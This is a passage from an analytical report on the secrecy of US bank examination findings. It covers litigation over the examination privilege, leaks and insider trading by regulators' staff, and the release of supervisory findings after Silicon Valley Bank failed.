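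Weinstein also doubted that most of the disputed material was opinion. In November 1973 an examiner had called Franklin's condition "extremely poor" and its liquidity "hazardous". Weinstein treated this as a "shorthand" statement of fact that summed up what the examiner had seen in the bank's records and heard from its staff. A good examiner's opinion does condense a lot of observation, but on this view nearly everything in an examination report is factual, and the privilege would protect very little of it. Ginsburg cited the decision but did not go that far, and presumed that the Fleet reports consisted at least partly of opinions.

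Weinstein let the OCC withhold its internal papers. These were summaries by an official in Washington who had not visited the bank, notes to prepare the Comptroller for a congressional hearing, and a review of the agency's past monitoring, which its chief counsel had requested after the bank failed. They contained no new facts about Franklin, and their value depended on officials being frank with their superiors. The result is a little awkward because Weinstein had stressed the public's interest in understanding why supervision failed, yet he protected the OCC's own analysis of that question.

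### Bankers Trust and the limits of ownership

The shareholders in the Fleet case had subpoenaed the agencies, but Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, sought the bank's own copies. It had sued Bankers Trust for fraud over two derivative contracts, claiming about $195 million, and wanted the Federal Reserve's examination reports on the bank's derivatives business. The Federal Reserve refused its request, finding no substantial need for the reports. Procter & Gamble then asked the trial judge to make Bankers Trust produce them. The judge said the bank examination privilege "doesn't exist" and ordered the bank to hand over the reports.

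The Federal Reserve's rule at the time required a bank to refuse to disclose confidential supervisory information even if a court ordered it to. Bankers Trust therefore risked criminal penalties if it obeyed the judge and contempt of court if it followed the rule. It asked the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, to cancel the order.

In *In re Bankers Trust Company* (1995), the Federal Reserve argued that its own procedure was the only way to obtain the documents. Under that procedure, Procter & Gamble would have had to subpoena the Federal Reserve, presumably in a separate action in Washington, for documents that its opponent, Bankers Trust, already had. Judge Bailey Brown rejected the Federal Reserve's argument.

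He began with Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which requires a party to produce relevant documents in its "possession, custody or control". Bankers Trust possessed the reports, and the rule applies regardless of who owns the documents.

That left a conflict between Rule 34 and the Federal Reserve's regulation. A valid regulation has the force of law, but an agency can only issue regulations that Congress has authorised. Brown concluded that Congress had not given the Federal Reserve the power to direct a party to disobey a court order. He therefore held that the part of the regulation requiring banks to keep refusing was invalid, but left the rest in place and advised banks to tell the Federal Reserve about any demand. Chief Judge Gilbert Merritt, concurring, doubted that Congress could constitutionally grant such a power, because courts cannot decide cases fairly without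 access to the evidence.

Brown held that the trial judge was plainly wrong about the privilege and cancelled the production order, so the ruling did not give Procter & Gamble the reports. The trial judge now had to separate fact from opinion, weigh at least the five factors before releasing any opinions, and consider redactions and a protective order. He also had to notify the Federal Reserve and let it intervene, because the privilege belongs to the Federal Reserve and not to the bank. The banking press still treated the ruling as a serious defeat. American Banker's *Court Gives Plaintiffs Access to Exam Reports* quoted a lawyer at the American Bankers Association who thought it shattered the safeguards that kept reports confidential.

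After this decision, the ownership clause still stops a bank from choosing to show its report to a buyer. But once a judge orders production, the Federal Reserve cannot refuse simply because it owns the report, and has to argue that particular passages are privileged and should remain so. The decision also makes a prosecution for theft much less plausible if a bank obeys a court order, since a valid order would presumably authorize it to hand over the report.

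### Where later courts disagree

A federal court in Maine had taken a different view of possession from Brown's, holding in 1991 that a bank does not have "possession, custody or control" of its examination reports. A federal court in Kansas had held in 1994 that plaintiffs must finish the regulator's procedure before asking a judge to compel production. In *Merchants Bank v. Vescio* (1997), the U.S. District Court for the District of Vermont rejected both decisions and followed the Sixth Circuit. The OCC continued to oppose production, explaining in a letter that same year that it had directed a bank's lawyers not to produce twelve years of examination reports, even for private inspection, because doing so would violate federal law.

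Appeals courts have also split over demands made directly to an agency. Judge Shira Scheindlin summarised the positions in *Wultz v. Bank of China Ltd* (2013). The Second, Fourth and Tenth Circuits generally require a litigant to complete the agency's own request procedure before asking a judge to compel disclosure. The Sixth, Ninth and D.C. Circuits generally give priority to the Federal Rules. Federal sovereign immunity prevents state courts from enforcing a subpoena against a federal agency.

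Scheindlin's court was in the Second Circuit, so she had to respect the OCC's procedure when the plaintiffs sought its documents. The plaintiffs were relatives of Daniel Wultz, who died after a 2006 suicide bombing in Tel Aviv. They accused Bank of China of aiding terrorism and wanted the OCC's criticisms of the bank's controls against money laundering. She refused for the time being to compel the OCC, but she ordered the bank to produce its copies. Sovereign immunity protects the government from being forced to act, and the OCC could not extend that protection to a private bank by regulation. This distinction seems sound, and it makes the split among the appeals courts less important in practice, because the bank usually has the examination report too.

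The OCC hurt its own case in Wultz by refusing to say clearly which documents it considered privileged. It warned against assuming that any category of documents automatically fell outside the privilege. Scheindlin held that this did not amount to claiming the privilege, so two large groups of documents lost any protection. The OCC did claim privilege over its entire examination reports, but she replied that courts had consistently found such reports at least partly factual, and that "factual" had its ordinary meaning, not the OCC's narrower one. She also thought the public interest in disclosure outweighed whatever privilege remained, according to Mondaq. The following month the OCC asked her to reconsider and vacate the order, according to vLex's *OCC Files Brief Urging U.S. District Court*.

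A regulator may do worse in court if it does not intervene at all. In *Bulls v. USAA Federal Savings Bank*, military families claimed that USAA had overcharged them on loans. USAA withheld about 18,500 documents that might contain non-public OCC information. The OCC knew about the dispute and chose not to intervene. In February 2023, Judge Terrence Boyle of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina cited *Bankers Trust* and his own similar 2020 ruling against JPMorgan Chase, and ordered USAA to produce the documents without redacting them for the privilege.

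Boyle's order does not separate facts from opinions or discuss the five factors, both of which Brown's opinion would require. It is therefore a weak precedent on how to balance those factors, but it illustrates how much the privilege depends on a regulator defending it. Regulators sometimes do defend it. When a retirement fund suing Bank of America demanded more than 30,000 documents, the Federal Reserve and the OCC filed briefs supporting the bank's refusal, according to Pinder (2015), a lawyer at the American Bankers Association.

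A plaintiff who obtains examination findings in a lawsuit normally cannot publish them. The documents in Bulls remained subject to a protective order, which Boyle enforced against the plaintiffs in the same ruling. USAA had accidentally given them an OCC supervisory letter during mediation, and he made them return it because the order limited mediation documents to use in mediation. A court can thus let one opponent read a finding while keeping it from depositors and competitors, which is not possible under FOIA.

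### The bank's own privileged documents

Banks also have privileges of their own. Suppose a bank's lawyer writes a memo concluding that the bank has probably broken a consumer lending law. The attorney-client privilege lets the bank withhold the memo from customers who sue. An examiner then asks to see it. A client who voluntarily shows a privileged document with an outsider normally gives up the privilege, so if the bank shows the examiner the memo, future plaintiffs might be able to obtain it too.

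Congress dealt with this in 2006, in a provision codified at 12 U.S.C. 1828(x). A person who submits information to a federal banking agency, a state bank supervisor or a foreign banking authority in the course of supervision does not waive any privilege against anyone else, so the customers still cannot get the memo from the bank. The statute does not preserve the privilege against the agency that received the information, and it does not make an ordinary business document privileged. It also does not protect the underlying facts, so the customers can still obtain the loan records and work out for themselves whether the bank broke the law.

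The original statute did not mention the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created in 2010. The bureau tried to reassure banks by arguing that disclosure demanded by an examiner is involuntary and so does not waive privilege. It relied on a federal court decision from Hawaii and a 1991 OCC letter, according to Mondaq's *Dodd Frank Update CFPB Treatment of Privileged Information*. Banks with damaging memos might reasonably have wanted firmer protection, and in December 2012 Congress added the bureau to the statute.

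Section 1828(x) covers what happens after a bank hands over a privileged document, but not whether the bank can refuse to. Regulators maintain that their power to examine banks lets them require banks to produce these documents. *Banking Regulators’ Examination Authority Does Not Override Attorney-Client Privilege*, a legal memorandum published by New York University, disputes this. The statute does, however, remove one of a bank's best practical reasons for refusing.

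A single examination file can therefore contain material under two privileges. The bank holds the attorney-client privilege over its lawyer's memo, and the regulator holds the privilege over the examiner's written opinion of the bank's lending. The bank's privilege is stronger. Customers who badly need the examiner's opinion can ask a judge to weigh that need against the regulator's interest in secrecy, but need alone does not overcome the attorney-client privilege.

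## Leaks and breaches of supervisory information

Leaks provide some evidence about the harm that secrecy is supposed to prevent, because a judge who orders a bank to produce an examination finding can limit who reads it, while a leak has no such limits. The best-known American cases all began inside a regulator rather than at a bank.

### From the New York Fed to Goldman Sachs

Rohit Bansal was an examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York from 2007 until March 2014, according to Courthouse News. That July he joined Goldman Sachs, where he helped advise other banks on mergers and regulation. He worked under Joseph Jiampietro, a managing director who had once advised the chairman of the FDIC.

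The fullest account of what followed is the Federal Reserve Board's *Order Regarding Cross Motions for Summary Disposition* (2021), an administrative law judge's ruling in the Board's case against Jiampietro. The public version omits the client banks' names and one bank's management rating, which was already seven years old.

Bansal had been the lead examiner of one of Jiampietro's main clients, which the order calls Bank A. When Bansal left the New York Fed, he signed a form that barred him from taking pay from Bank A for a year. Goldman's outside lawyers thought he could still work on the bank's affairs if he did not deal with it directly. New York State's Department of Financial Services later said that his work for the bank had violated the restriction.

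Jason Gross, a junior employee at Bansal's old employer, also emailed confidential documents to Bansal's personal address, and Bansal forwarded them to his work address and to colleagues, according to Inquirer Business' *Goldman Sachs fined $50 million in 'revolving-door' case*. Courthouse News puts the total at about 35 documents.

In August 2014 Bansal emailed Jiampietro parts of a draft framework that Federal Reserve examiners had been testing. It covered how banks manage risk across all their businesses, and Jiampietro later testified that it interested him because he knew of no public rule on the subject. Bansal called the documents "highly confidential" and asked him not to distribute them, and Jiampietro replied that he wouldn't. Three days later, Goldman gave a second bank a presentation that included passages copied or paraphrased from the draft, so the client in effect saw the examiners'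 criteria.

The September leak concerned Bank A's new rating, which the bank was due to learn at a meeting on 24 September. Bank A was considering a deal that would take it past $50 billion in assets, and its management rating could complicate approval. The night before the meeting, after dinner with former colleagues from the New York Fed, Bansal emailed Jiampietro that there would be no upgrade. They then spoke for ten minutes. Within a minute of hanging up, Jiampietro called Bank A's chief financial officer, and they talked for an hour. Jiampietro denied passing on the rating in that call, but the judge did not find this credible. The next day he told colleagues at Goldman about the rating.

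On 26 September Bansal circulated another confidential analysis during an internal conference call, and Goldman's lawyers and compliance staff began to investigate. Jiampietro told them about a pile of documents that Bansal had left on his desk, which included examination reports and non-public enforcement actions. He said he had never looked at them. Goldman fired both men a week later.

Gross and Bansal pleaded guilty in November 2015 to theft of government property, which carried up to a year in prison, according to Newsday and Pierson and Raymond of Reuters. The Board permanently barred Bansal from banking. The charges fit the theory that a finding is government property, but neither man went to trial, so no jury had to decide whether emailing a copy of a document is theft.

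Goldman paid two penalties:

- **New York State, October 2015.** Goldman paid $50 million and admitted that it had failed to supervise Bansal properly. For three years it could not accept new work that required the state to authorise disclosure of CSI.
- **The Federal Reserve, August 2016.** The Federal Reserve Board (2016) fined Goldman $36.3 million for using CSI in presentations to win business. It also found that Goldman had lacked adequate policies and training since at least 2012.

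The second penalty was awkward for the Federal Reserve, as Protess (2016) pointed out, because the leak had started there.

### The case against Jiampietro

The Board took almost six years to finish its case against Jiampietro. In August 2016 it sought to ban him from banking and fine him $337,500. A first judge recommended a decision, but the Board vacated it in 2018 after the Supreme Court ruled in Lucia v. SEC on how agencies appoint their in-house judges, and the case started again.

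Jiampietro argued that the Board's rule did not cover him. The clause the Board relied on began by referring to CSI "made available under this section", and the Board had not made these documents available to anyone at Goldman. The second judge replied that the clause also bound "any person in possession of such information". She thought it would make no sense to restrict people who had obtained findings properly while leaving everyone else free to use stolen ones. She was right about the policy, but "such information" most naturally refers to what the Board had released, so Jiampietro's reading was at least defensible. The 2020 rule removed the ambiguity by banning unauthorised use by anyone who has CSI, but it came too late for his case.

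The judge also held that someone could break the rule without knowing that the information was protected, if there were clear signs that it was confidential and belonged to a regulator. Merely receiving the information did not break the rule. She found that Jiampietro had broken the rule by sharing Bank A's rating, and had breached his duty to Goldman by doing nothing about the August email.

The case ended with several disputes unresolved, including whether Jiampietro had read the other documents and whether he was culpable enough to deserve a ban. The most serious allegation, that he had asked Bansal to obtain CSI, also rested on disputed testimony. In April 2022 he agreed to a permanent ban, which the Federal Reserve Board (2022) announced without mentioning a fine.

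The case provides little evidence of the harms that usually justify secrecy. The Board's original charges mentioned possible prejudice to depositors, but its lawyers did not pursue the point and the judge took it for boilerplate. The losses described in the order were Goldman's own, and they came from the leak being discovered: the state penalty and more than $7 million in legal fees and other costs. The judge accepted an expert's view that leaks could make bank managers less candid with examiners, but this was a general prediction, not an observation about Bank A. The leak more obviously harmed fair competition, since Goldman was selling advice based on documents that its rivals presumably did not have.

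Jiampietro also testified that he had received "all sorts of information that I now know was CSI" from client banks, and that Goldman had never trained him on the subject. He had an interest in saying so, but the Board's lawyers had also identified numerous earlier instances of clients giving him CSI with no sign of permission. Banks may therefore have broken the rule fairly often when they hired advisers, without any publicly visible harm.

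### An examiner who traded on what he knew

Robert Brian Thompson, an examiner and senior manager at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, used confidential information to trade for himself. Between October 2020 and February 2024 he made 69 trades in the securities of seven financial institutions, for a profit of about $771,678, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Senior Manager of Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond Pleads Guilty*.

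The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, sued a former Federal Reserve examiner over trades in two banks he supervised. The SEC (2024) alleged that in October 2023 he saw a preview of one bank's good results, bought $678,000 of its stock hours before the announcement, and made $79,346. It also alleged that in January 2024 he learned the other bank was about to report unexpected loan losses of hundreds of millions of dollars, bought thousands of put options, which gain value when a share price falls, and made $505,527. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Fed Examiner to Pay Out Insider-Trading Gains in SEC Action* (2025) named the banks as Capital One and New York Community Bancorp.

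The Richmond Fed required staff like Thompson to declare their financial interests every year. From 2020 to 2024 he falsely declared that he owned no shares in any publicly traded financial institution. Such declarations mainly catch people who are careless or honest, and Thompson lied deliberately. The SEC's investigation began in its market abuse unit, which analysed his trading using the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database of orders and trades in American markets.

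Thompson pleaded guilty in November 2024 to insider trading and making false statements. The Justice Department described CSI as the Board's property but did not charge him with stealing it. Prosecutors did not need to rely on the Board's ownership of CSI, and insider trading carries a maximum sentence of 20 years in prison, far longer than the maximum for the misdemeanour in the Goldman case.

In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2024), prosecutors and the former Fed employee agreed to recommend a higher offence level because he had abused a position of trust, and he agreed to forfeit all of his profits. At the hearing in March 2025, the court considered whether someone who worked for a regulator deserved a harsher sentence than other first-time offenders (WTVR, *'How big is your house?' Judge asks while sentencing ex-Fed worker*, 2025). The court sentenced him to 24 months.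 The SEC (2025) then obtained a judgment for $584,873 plus interest, but counted the criminal forfeiture as payment.

In both of the SEC's examples, Thompson traded on news that the bank itself was about to publish. Publishing examination findings would not have stopped those trades, because examiners would still see some figures before investors do. But if the regulator published the findings promptly, trading on them would be less profitable, because a dishonest examiner would have less time to use what he knows.

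### Carmen Segarra's recordings

The recordings that Carmen Segarra made at the New York Fed revealed more about the New York Fed's behaviour than about any bank's finances. They also supported the findings of an earlier secret report. In 2009 William Dudley, the New York Fed's president, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to investigate why it had failed to see the financial crisis coming. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, reports that Beim could question anyone as long as the results stayed secret.

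Beim's 27-page report described supervisors who deferred to banks and managers who watered down examiners' findings. One supervisor told him that within three weeks of starting the job he "saw the capture set in", meaning that banks had co-opted their regulator. Senior officials asked Beim to remove the remark, and he refused. Dudley thanked him for the report and, according to Beim, never contacted him about it again.

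Beim had recommended hiring expert examiners who were willing to speak up. In October 2011, the New York Fed hired Segarra, a lawyer who had worked in compliance for more than 13 years, and stationed her inside Goldman Sachs. Worried by what she saw there, she secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings and conversations. The New York Fed fired her after seven months. She sued, claiming that it had retaliated against her for refusing to change a negative finding about Goldman. A judge dismissed the case without ruling on the merits, but a document that her lawyer filed revealed the recordings. ProPublica and the radio programme This American Life published excerpts in 2014.

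Many of the recordings concern a deal between Goldman and the Spanish bank Santander in January 2012. Santander needed to show regulators that it had enough capital, so it transferred some shares in its Brazilian subsidiary to Goldman, which would hold them for a few years and then return them, for a fee of about $40 million. Michael Silva, who led the New York Fed's team at Goldman, called the deal "legal but shady" because it could make Santander look healthier than it was.

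Segarra found a clause that seemed to require Goldman to get a "no objection" from the New York Fed. At a meeting, a Goldman executive said the clause was only for Goldman's benefit, and the examiners moved on. Afterwards one of them worried that the team had been too aggressive and might have discouraged Goldman from telling them about similar deals in future. The examiner was using the cooperation argument, which courts have accepted as a reason for secrecy, as a reason to go easy on a bank. Judge Wright had warned in Heimann that too much concern for good relations could defeat the purpose of regulation, and the recording is a fairly good example of what he meant.

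In another recording, made a week before she lost her job, Segarra's boss spent much of a 40-minute meeting trying to persuade her to drop her conclusion that Goldman had no policy on conflicts of interest. She was willing to be overruled after she submitted her findings, but would not change them herself.

The New York Fed rejected her allegations about its supervision and said it had fired her purely for poor performance. Some colleagues had found her abrasive. The recordings can show that her boss pressed her to change a finding, but not why she was fired or whether the finding was right. Secrecy also made it harder to hear the other side. Silva declined to comment, citing the ban on disclosing unpublished supervisory material and her pending appeal.

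Beim's report supports both sides of the argument about candour. He said his team was bolder because it expected the report to remain internal, as defenders of secrecy would predict. But secrecy also made the report easy to ignore, and Beim found that excessive secrecy inside the New York Fed hindered action. Congress's commission on the crisis published his report in 2011 among hundreds of other documents, and hardly anyone noticed. Segarra's recordings had more effect. Goldman changed its conflicts of interest policy, and a Senate banking subcommittee scheduled a hearing on whether the New York Fed was too soft on banks, according to *The Carmen Segarra Tapes*, ProPublica's page on the series.

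### Hackers and the 72-hour promise

Hackers can also obtain supervisory information by breaking into a regulator's systems. In July 2026 the FDIC, the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued a joint statement on highly sensitive information in bank examinations, which aims to reduce that risk. The agencies will use stronger security procedures, such as reading material at the bank instead of transferring it to their own systems, while keeping access to it throughout an examination. They also promised to tell affected banks about any potential or confirmed material data breach involving CSI as soon as practicable and within 72 hours of discovering it, unless legal restrictions apply (FDIC, 2026).

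If examiners read documents on site, there should be fewer copies for hackers to steal. This does less to protect what examiners write afterwards, since their reports, ratings and emails still have to be stored somewhere. It also would not have stopped Gross, because he was sending out documents that the New York Fed already had.

The promise of notice also has limits. The 72 hours start when an agency discovers a breach, so a bank could remain unaware of an intrusion for as long as the agency does. The agencies presumably also decide whether a breach is "material". Pape (2026), in *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks*, noted that a codified rule gives banks 36 hours to report a serious breach to their regulators, whereas the regulators gave themselves twice as long, "in a memo nobody can enforce". A bank that heard about a breach after two weeks could complain, but the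 statement would give it no obvious way to enforce the deadline.

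## Silicon Valley Bank and findings published after failure

The leaks from the New York Fed revealed fragments of its work. After Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve itself published years of supervisory ratings and findings on the bank. Outsiders could then compare what examiners had told the bank with what it had told investors.

SVB, based in Santa Clara, California, served technology start-ups and the venture capital firms that fund them. The San Francisco Fed and California's banking department supervised it jointly. SVB's assets grew from about $50 billion at the start of 2018 to more than $200 billion by the end of 2021, as its customers deposited the money they raised. It put much of this money into long-term government and mortgage bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. At the end of 2022, about 94% of its deposits were uninsured.

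On 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank's holding company announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise $2 billion from investors. Customers asked to withdraw $42 billion on 9 March and another $100 billion on 10 March, the day California's regulator closed the bank. The FDIC later estimated the loss to the deposit insurance fund at about $16.1 billion.

### What examiners knew and what outsiders could see

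*Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), by the Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General (OIG), has the fullest chronology and is the source of the confidential findings below. The public information comes partly from *Bank Financial Disclosures* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. An MRIA, or matter requiring immediate attention, is a more urgent form of MRA.

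| Date | What supervisors had found | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | Composite rating 2, liquidity 1. An MRA on liquidity risk, because SVB relied on deposits that could leave quickly | Fast growth, with assets nearing $70 billion that year |
| February to May 2021 | Three MRIAs on technology and two MRAs on risk management and credit review. Ratings unchanged | Assets above $100 billion |
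| November 2021 | "Foundational" weaknesses in liquidity stress tests and emergency funding plans | Record earnings for 2021 |
| May 2022 | Three MRIAs on the board of directors, risk management and internal audit | An annual filing for 2021 that showed the bank losing economic value if interest rates rose |
| August 2022 | Composite and management ratings cut to 3, liquidity to 2 | Rising interest rates and a falling share price |
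| November 2022 | Unreliable models of interest rate risk, with an MRA to follow | A share price fall of almost 30% after an earnings call |
| February 2023 | A staff presentation to the Board of Governors, showing unrealised losses at 110% of SVB's capital the previous autumn | An annual filing for 2022 that left out the economic value results |

Investors could see much of the danger at SVB without the confidential findings. American banks report the market value of their bonds as well as the book value, so a careful reader of SVB's accounts could see that it held a lot of long-term bonds and work out roughly how much it had lost on them. Secrecy mainly hid the examiners' view that the board overseeing these risks was ineffective and the models used to manage them were unreliable.

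Secrecy also hid how slowly the supervisors acted. SVB's August 2022 ratings came from a review that had begun in September 2021. San Francisco examiners proposed a lower liquidity rating that autumn, but officials put off the decision for six months to gather more evidence, partly because another team had rated the bank highly that May. They also planned a memorandum of understanding, an informal and normally unpublished agreement to fix problems, but SVB failed before they issued it. Its liquidity rating was still 2, which the inspector general thought did not match the bank's condition.

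SVB's managers and directors knew about most of these findings and could see how long the supervisors were taking. Shareholders, depositors and Congress didn't have this information, so nobody outside could press the Federal Reserve to move faster. Two months after the failure, Clothilde Hewlett, California's banking commissioner, told senators that the regulators had raised concerns about liquidity from 2021 and interest rates from 2022, but that the timelines for fixing them "were not acceptable" (Hewlett (2023)).

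### Why the findings came out

The Federal Reserve (2023) published a review of SVB's failure on 28 April, seven weeks after the bank failed. Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, led the review. In his cover letter, he called the failure "a textbook case of mismanagement" by the bank and said supervisors had not acted forcefully enough. The review contained ratings and other supervisory material that SVB could not legally have published itself. The Federal Reserve justified the release by citing the failure's exceptional consequences for the banking system and because the bank and its holding company were no longer going concerns. The oldest reason for secrecy, preventing bank runs, no longer applied to SVB because it had already failed.

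The Board chose to publish Barr's review, but the law required a separate report from its inspector general. Under section 38(k) of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act, when a bank failure costs the deposit insurance fund more than $50 million, the inspector general of the agency that supervised the bank must determine why the loss occurred, review the supervision and recommend improvements. The inspector general must also release the report on request and cannot use Exemption 8 to remove information about the bank, but may withhold customers' names. SVB's ratings would therefore have become public by that autumn even if the Board had released nothing.

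This is close to what ACUS recommended for failed banks in 1995, but it applies to one report rather than the whole examination file. Outsiders still depend on the inspector general to decide which emails and draft ratings matter.

The law also complicates the argument that examiners need secrecy to be candid. SVB's examiners worked for years under a statute that would expose their judgements if the bank's failure was costly. The prospect of disclosure may have made them more cautious, but they probably did not expect SVB to fail. Their caution looks more like reluctance to contradict colleagues without overwhelming evidence, which persisted despite confidentiality.

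Reports on failed banks also give a skewed picture of supervision. When a bank ignores an examiner's MRA and collapses, the inspector general writes a report, but the public never hears about the MRAs that led banks to fix their problems. SVB's record is good evidence that confidential supervision can fail badly, but we can't learn much from it about how often supervision works.

### What a listed bank must tell its investors

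SVB's holding company was publicly traded, so securities law required it to disclose material risks, including trends likely to affect its results. The Federal Reserve's confidentiality rule barred it from disclosing examiners' findings about some of those risks. The Board had already refused to make an exception for securities disclosures, so a bank in this position has to obey both laws.

Lawyers can usually do this by describing the facts in the bank's own records without mentioning the examiners. Deciding which of those facts are material is harder. SEC staff told GAO that materiality depends on the circumstances and that companies typically consult lawyers about it.

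SVB had a lot that it could have disclosed on this basis. Barr's review found that SVB had exceeded its own limits on interest rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022. In April 2022 the bank changed its assumptions about how long deposits would stay, which made the risk look smaller without reducing it. SVB told investors in its annual filings that it monitored interest rate risk on an ongoing basis, but the filings did not mention that it had exceeded its limits.

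The secrecy rule does not explain this omission. GAO compared the failed banks with the holding companies of four banks that survived. One of the four disclosed that one of its modeled scenarios had breached a limit by less than a percentage point, and that the company had decided not to act. SVB could have published the same kind of information, although it would have had worse results to report.

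A bank will find it harder to disclose a material fact without mentioning its examiners when the fact is something the regulator has done. In September 2022 the Board told SVB that it was not "well managed", and restricted its holding company from taking on certain new financial activities, including some acquisitions. An investor who expected the company to grow by buying other firms would want to know about the restriction. The company could say that it planned no acquisitions, but it could not explain why without revealing its ratings. Warning that regulators "may" impose restrictions is also risky when they already have, because investors can reasonably infer that they haven't.

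In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), which did not involve a bank, the Supreme Court held that private investors cannot use the SEC's main anti-fraud rule to sue over a pure omission, even if the company had a duty to disclose the information. They must point to a statement that the omission made misleading. A bank that says nothing about the quality of its risk management is therefore safer from such suits than one that praises it after receiving an MRA on the subject. This gives lawyers a reason to make filings bland, which doesn't help investors.

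SVB's failure at least made evidence easier to get for anyone suing over it. They could read the main findings on the Federal Reserve's website, whereas the Fleet shareholders had to go to court for examination reports that might show what executives knew.

Auditors can learn of supervisory findings that shareholders can't see. Early in 2023, examiners told KPMG, SVB's auditor, about weaknesses they had found in the bank's internal audit department. KPMG replied that it had stopped relying on that department three or four years earlier. It had nevertheless given SVB a clean audit opinion, as it did for Signature Bank and First Republic, which also failed that spring. A clean opinion on the accounts doesn't certify that a bank is well run, but depositors could easily have taken it as reassurance. A report from the Senate Homeland Security Committee (2025) also criticised KPMG for signing a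 letter, hours before the run, that used outdated financial data to support SVB's final attempt to raise money.

Neither Signature nor First Republic had a holding company, so the FDIC, rather than the SEC, reviewed their annual filings. The FDIC had access to both banks' examination findings, but GAO found that FDIC staff mostly checked whether each required section was present and did not analyse whether the contents would mislead investors. Shareholders in the two banks lost more than $29 billion. GAO asked Congress to reconsider who should review such filings, and asked the SEC to explain when a breached risk limit is material. The SEC disagreed with the second recommendation, saying it already gives companies feedback after they file.

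### Earlier discipline or an earlier run

If the Federal Reserve had published its findings as it made them, investors might have forced SVB to change course, or depositors might have withdrawn their money sooner. The outcome would have depended heavily on what the Fed published and when.

Publishing the ratings alone would probably have done harm. Until August 2022, SVB had a composite rating of 2 and a liquidity rating of 1, the best possible, though it later ran out of liquidity. The Federal Reserve OIG found that the supervisors' planning model had recommended only 50 hours of work on SVB's liquidity in 2019 and again in 2020, and that supervisors cancelled five examinations during the pandemic. A depositor who saw the liquidity rating would not have known how little work it might be based on, which supports the worry that good public ratings would mislead people.

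The written findings would have been more useful. In the 2019 MRA, supervisors pointed out that SVB's deposits came largely from one kind of customer and could move in large amounts. Interest rates were low and the bank was about a third of its later size, so it had time to find other customers or hold shorter bonds. Shareholders might have pressed it to do so, but they could already see the growth and the reliance on technology companies, and many seem to have liked both.

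By late 2022, publication would have been much more dangerous. SVB's customers were mostly uninsured, worked in the same industry and could all move their money at once. Officials at the Federal Reserve and the OCC told GAO that a public warning from an auditor about a bank's survival could undermine confidence, and two investor representatives thought such a warning could cause the failure it predicted. A warning from the government would presumably be at least as alarming. But bad news did not always cause a run. After the earnings call that autumn, SVB's share price fell by almost 30% while most of its deposits stayed. The run came the following March, when the bank announced a loss and asked for new capital on the same day that another bank, Silvergate, said it was closing.

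An earlier run might also have done less damage. SVB's unrealised losses were about $1.6 billion at the end of 2021 and about $17.7 billion a year later, more than its $15.5 billion of equity. If depositors had left at the beginning of 2022, SVB could probably have sold its bonds and repaid most of them, though a run on a $200 billion bank would still have frightened customers of other banks. Most of the losses built up while the findings about SVB stayed secret, and the bank did not recover, so its case does not fit the usual argument against publication, which assumes that a run destroys a bank that would otherwise recover.

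On balance, SVB's case is a stronger argument for publishing specific findings early, while a bank can still fix the problems cheaply, than for publishing ratings or announcing a downgrade in the middle of a crisis. Studies of regulators that publish their findings are a better test than one failed bank. Publication can also reveal only what examiners have already concluded. Rosengren and Comati (2026) argue that SVB's risk management problems were long-standing, and that American supervisors tend to act aggressively once risks have turned into losses, not when banks first take them. If they are right, published findings would often come too late as well.

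### The Starling review

Official accounts of the failure disagree about why the supervisors were slow. According to bankregblog's *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, Barr's letter partly blamed a change in supervisory policy that lowered standards. The change took place under Randal Quarles, vice chair for supervision until October 2021. The law firm Davis Polk pointed out that the inspector general did not blame Quarles's policies for a less assertive culture and was more critical of the staff. Publishing the facts did not settle the disagreement, even though both reports used much the same confidential record.

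Michelle Bowman, the current vice chair, commissioned another review from the consulting firm Starling. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* said that Barr's staff had worked quickly and within a limited scope, and that the new effort was "not about assigning blame". Senator Elizabeth Warren doubted this and questioned Starling's connections to Quarles. A July 2026 letter on the Senate Banking Committee (2026) website asked the inspector general to look into the contract as possible waste.

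Bowman outlined the preliminary findings in London on 18 September, before the Federal Reserve had released the full report. The review found that supervisors knew or should have known about SVB's main vulnerabilities by March 2022, a year before it failed, but did not act promptly. Bowman blamed a "culture of risk aversion", in which some staff thought it safer to do nothing unless they were certain, and confusion about who had the authority to decide. The review cleared Quarles and the 2018 loosening of banking rules of causing the delays. Warren said the review appeared to "rewrite history", according to NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026).

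The review also found no evidence that social media had started or accelerated the run. The Tribune's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure* reports that about 96% of the online discussion of the run came after the failure was inevitable. This weakens the claim that SVB fell to a new kind of panic that no supervisor could have foreseen, though it doesn't rule out a role for private messages between venture capitalists.

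Campbell (2026) noted in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* that the preliminary report mostly assessed three earlier government reviews and left new insights for later. The report's account of hesitation nevertheless fits the inspector general's chronology well, especially the six-month wait for more evidence. The claim about Quarles is harder to judge, because a change in culture can affect examiners without any written order and can outlast the person who caused it.

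In October Bowman used the review to argue for reorganising the Federal Reserve's supervision. She said committees had become "a source for plausible deniability", according to The Standard's *Fed plans to overhaul bank supervision responsibilities, Bowman says*, and announced five supervisory regions, each with one accountable leader. Examiners will also send senior officials monthly reports of unresolved concerns. These changes may speed up decisions, but outsiders won't be able to check whether they have until another bank fails.

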